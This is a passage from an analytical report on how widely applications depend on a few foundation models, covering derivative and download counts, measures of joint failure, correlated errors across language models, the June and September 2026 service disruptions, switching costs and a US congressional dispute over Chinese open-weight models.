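| Longpre and colleagues, year to August 2025 | Share of downloads of new models of all kinds, by uploader | 4.6% |
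| Lambert and Brand, February 2026 | Share of that month's new derivatives of about 1,500 language models | 69% |
| Constellation Research, August 2026 | Derivatives on Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| Fortune, August 2026 | Derivatives claimed by Alibaba | Over 300,000 |
| 凤凰网, November 2026 | Derivatives on Hugging Face | Over 170,000 |

### From repositories to products

Most derivatives get very little use. In August 2026, 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, 华尔街见闻 reports. At least 70% of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives are therefore barely downloaded, because even if all of those top repositories (about 44,000) were Qwen derivatives, 107,000 others would still be among the repositories that share the remaining 0.8% of downloads.

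Longpre and colleagues found that the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 by downloads in at least one week accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's March report attributes that share to the 200 most downloaded models, which seems to be a misreading of this finding.

The number of derivatives can also rise without more developers choosing a model. 凤凰网 reported that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new Hugging Face repositories in September 2026, though these repositories include datasets and small apps as well as models.

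Downloads are a better sign of use, but they can be hard to interpret. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for searching text by meaning, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. After removing repeat downloads, Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion for all models over five years. Of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026, 13 are dated 2022, and some of those may be older because of how Hugging Face dated its early models.

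Longpre and colleagues treat most downloads of such old models as noise from outdated software. Hugging Face's summer report takes them as a sign that developers have built the models into their work. Each explanation probably holds for some of the downloads. A search model from 2022 may still be running inside many products whose makers have had no reason to replace it. A filter that ignores models more than a year old would hide this dependence.

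No formula converts the download count or the derivative count into a number of products. A company can download a model once, store a copy and use it to serve millions of customers, while an automated test with no customers may download the same model every day. An application that uses an open model through a hosting company adds no downloads of its own. Private derivatives are not counted, however many people use the products built on them.

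## Judging whether shared dependence does harm

When a high share of applications depend on one developer, a problem there could reach many of them, but the share doesn't measure how often problems occur or how much damage they do. Shared dependence can do harm in two ways. Applications that share a model may fail the same people, which researchers test for by counting joint failures. They may also lose access to the model, which can be tested for by checking whether a product keeps working without its usual supplier.

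### How a more accurate tool can worsen decisions

The 2021 argument about homogenization mainly concerned defects that spread. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluators or an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking, then hires the highest-ranked person still available.

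Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each firm's own evaluators rank the candidates correctly 80% of the time and otherwise put the best one last, leaving the other two in order. An algorithm makes this mistake only 10% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the best candidate goes unhired in 10% of cases. If each firm relies on its own evaluators, and these err independently, the best candidate goes unhired in only 4% of cases, because both sets of evaluators have to be wrong.

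Even so, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| The firm's choice | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own evaluators | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 5.85 | 5.00 |

Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and the average value of a hire falls from 5.30 to 5.00.

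Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap exists in several standard models of ranking, but the loss is often small. It is about 4% in one of their examples, and in another, with three firms, each firm's payoff falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, sharing it is better for everyone, and in one common ranking model the lack of independence makes no difference. The argument also requires firms to compete for the same people, so it doesn't carry over directly to cases such as two companies' customer-service chatbots.

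### Measuring joint failure

*Picking on the Same Person* introduced a ratio for measuring outcome homogenization:

ratio = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, both would wrongly reject 4% of applicants. If the observed figure is 12%, the ratio of observed to expected is 12/4 = 3. Chance alone would produce a ratio of 1.

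The ratio can go higher when failures are rarer. Two lenders that always make identical mistakes have a ratio of 5 if each wrongly rejects 20% of applicants, but 50 if each wrongly rejects 2%. The second pair harms a tenth as many people, so the ratio is best read alongside the number of people affected.

A high ratio also doesn't prove that the lenders share anything. Suppose a third of applicants have thin credit files, and each lender independently and wrongly rejects 60% of them and no one else. Each lender then wrongly rejects 20% of all applicants, and both reject the same 12%, so the ratio is again 3. Within the thin-file group it is exactly 1. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that conclusions about AI models can change drastically with the definition of independence and with the choice of models and test questions. The harm to an applicant whom both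 lenders reject is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy differs, because using a different model might not help if the problem is the thin file.

### What the sharing experiments found

*Picking on the Same Person* uses controlled comparisons to isolate the effect of sharing. The first comparisons used simple models trained for several prediction tasks on German loan records and US census data. In one condition, all the models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from different people in the same dataset. Sharing the records generally raised the ratio even though error rates barely changed, but in some cases it made no difference or lowered the ratio. In the census data, the ratio was close to 1 for racial groups and clearly higher for individuals, so an audit that only compares groups could miss people whom every system fails.

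*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains when developers can avoid joint failures without collecting more data. When errors come from randomness in training, several models trained on the same data can make different mistakes. But if the data happens to include nobody from a small group of qualified applicants, every model may reject that group, and retraining on the same data won't help.

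In the experiments on foundation models, the researchers used photos of celebrities to build systems that detect earrings and necklaces. They trained some from scratch, fine-tuned others from CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, and made the rest by "probing", which leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output. The systems trained from scratch had the highest ratio, although the researchers had expected them to have the lowest because they shared no foundation model. The researchers suspect that these systems had learned quirks of the celebrity photos, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others.

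Probing did produce a higher ratio than fine-tuning, as they had predicted, and it also did so with RoBERTa, a language model they adapted to four text-classification tasks. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged gave about the same ratio as one that could change all of them. The proportion of weights that two systems share is thus a poor guide to how often they fail together, and this is probably also true for two derivatives in a Hugging Face family tree. Many current applications send prompts to an unmodified model, which is closer to probing than to fine-tuning. That might make them more prone to joint failure, though CLIP and RoBERTa are far smaller than the models these applications use.

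### Whether models from different developers err together

If models from different developers made unrelated mistakes, an industry with many suppliers would be well protected from shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether mistakes are unrelated, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%.

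A shared developer explains little of the agreement between models on Helm. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both missed, and coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement about 14 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, while a shared developer added 7 and a shared architecture 8.

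The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Two models can choose the same misleading option without having anything in common.

Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Tempting wrong answers can't be the whole explanation for agreement that close. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. The match could indicate an undisclosed dependency or a mistake in the leaderboard's records, but either way, comparing errors can flag relationships that documents and model cards leave out.

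More recent work also finds shared errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a system of several models is. Supplier counts and the HHI therefore probably understate homogenization, since they treat any two suppliers as fully distinct.

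Using several models still helps, because errors from a single model are even more alike than errors from different models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents running on one model had the predictive power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés to estimate the benefit of firms using different language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If every firm uses the same model for the same job description, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. If the firms' rankings were completely unrelated, only 0.3% would get none (0.75 to the power of 20). Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates for any firm.

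The results were less clear when the simulation allowed each firm to hire only one person. Because the number of jobs was fixed, sharing a model mostly changed who got hired and where. Successful applicants did best when all firms used one model, since the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Firms did worst in that case. They hired the strongest candidates when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, the reverse of what happens in Kleinberg and Raghavan's trap.

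### When a model becomes unavailable

In June 2026, many companies suddenly lost access to two leading models. On 12 June, a White House directive banned foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably identify those users in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that products with Fable 5 built in could be interrupted even at companies whose American staff the ban did not target.

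Futurum Group's *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model* points out that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. A product that could run on Opus 4.8 therefore had a replacement from the same supplier, while one that needed Fable 5's abilities did not. Counting how many products depend on each developer would miss this difference.

Having another model from the same developer was less useful on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from users in the United States. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) reported problems with fifteen OpenAI services and several Anthropic models, and that some users couldn't get Google's Gemini to work either. The number of complaints doesn't show how many downstream applications stopped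 working. The providers identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, so the timing could have been a coincidence or the result of an undiscovered dependency.

Multi-homing protects an application much less when its suppliers' outages overlap. Suppose two suppliers are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, an application that can use either supplier loses both for only about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime coincides with the other's, it loses both for 44 hours. This could happen if both suppliers rent servers from the same cloud company. Developers also have to test the fallback before an outage, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

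### Switching and market concentration

A supplier can also change its terms. From 5 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use Claude through outside tools such as OpenClaw unless they bought extra usage or paid for API access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. This was effectively a price rise for these users. Anthropic also cracked down on unauthorized use of Claude by other tools, including OpenCode. OpenCode's creator responded by announcing that the company would work with OpenAI to let customers of OpenAI's coding agent use their subscriptions in OpenCode, according to VentureBeat.

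The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the market for foundation models, though fiercely competitive now, may become more concentrated. Training a leading model costs a huge amount, while serving one more customer costs little, so a developer with many customers can spread the training cost more widely than a smaller rival. One model can also serve many industries. Korinek and Vipra worry that a few companies could come to dominate the market, and that companies that control several stages of the supply chain could use their position in one to gain an advantage in another.

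The frequent changes of market leader seem to count against lock-in. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in enterprise spending within about two years, which would have been difficult if customers couldn't easily switch. But far more enterprise teams upgraded to a new model from their existing vendor than switched vendors. That could mean that switching is hard, or just that the existing vendor's new model was good enough.

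Easy switching doesn't necessarily prevent concentration, however, because customers may all move to whichever model is best at the moment. Menlo's figures fit this pattern, since spending became more concentrated in 2026 even though the leader had recently changed. Easy switching limits how much a dominant supplier can raise its prices, because customers can leave. It does much less to reduce shared errors, since most applications may still run on the same model at any given time.

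### Weights that a supplier cannot switch off

A supplier cannot cut off a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers, but it can still withhold newer versions or release them under a different licence.

This protection matters in a US dispute over Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of these models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, wrote that the chairs warned removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), those figures come from a comparison with Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. For AI models, the chairs write only that replacement "can take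 months of work".

The companies' own estimates also suggest that switching models takes months at most. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It expected to need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. If earlier press reports that it had used Qwen are right, the company has already replaced one Chinese base model with another.

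The chairs' argument that the models are hard to find is stronger. Developers can rename a downloaded model, modify it and put it inside other products, which makes it much harder to locate than a radio on a cell tower. The public learned what Composer 2 was built on only after an independent developer identified the base model. Removing Chinese models from the whole economy could therefore take years, even if each replacement took months. Spending records would help little, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

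Companies have good reasons to use these Chinese models, which are cheaper than the leading American ones, can perform nearly as well and are easy to customize. Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. The committees accept that this arrangement greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said that adding Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to the company's code-review system gave better results than using only American models, according to 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026). Critics fear hidden backdoors, but according to the same article, there is no evidence so far that these are widespread.

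Companies that download the same model still share its defects, and these could be harder to fix. An API provider can correct a defect for every customer at once, while each company that runs its own copy has to learn about the problem and replace the model itself. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from, which would help companies find out whether a defect affects them.
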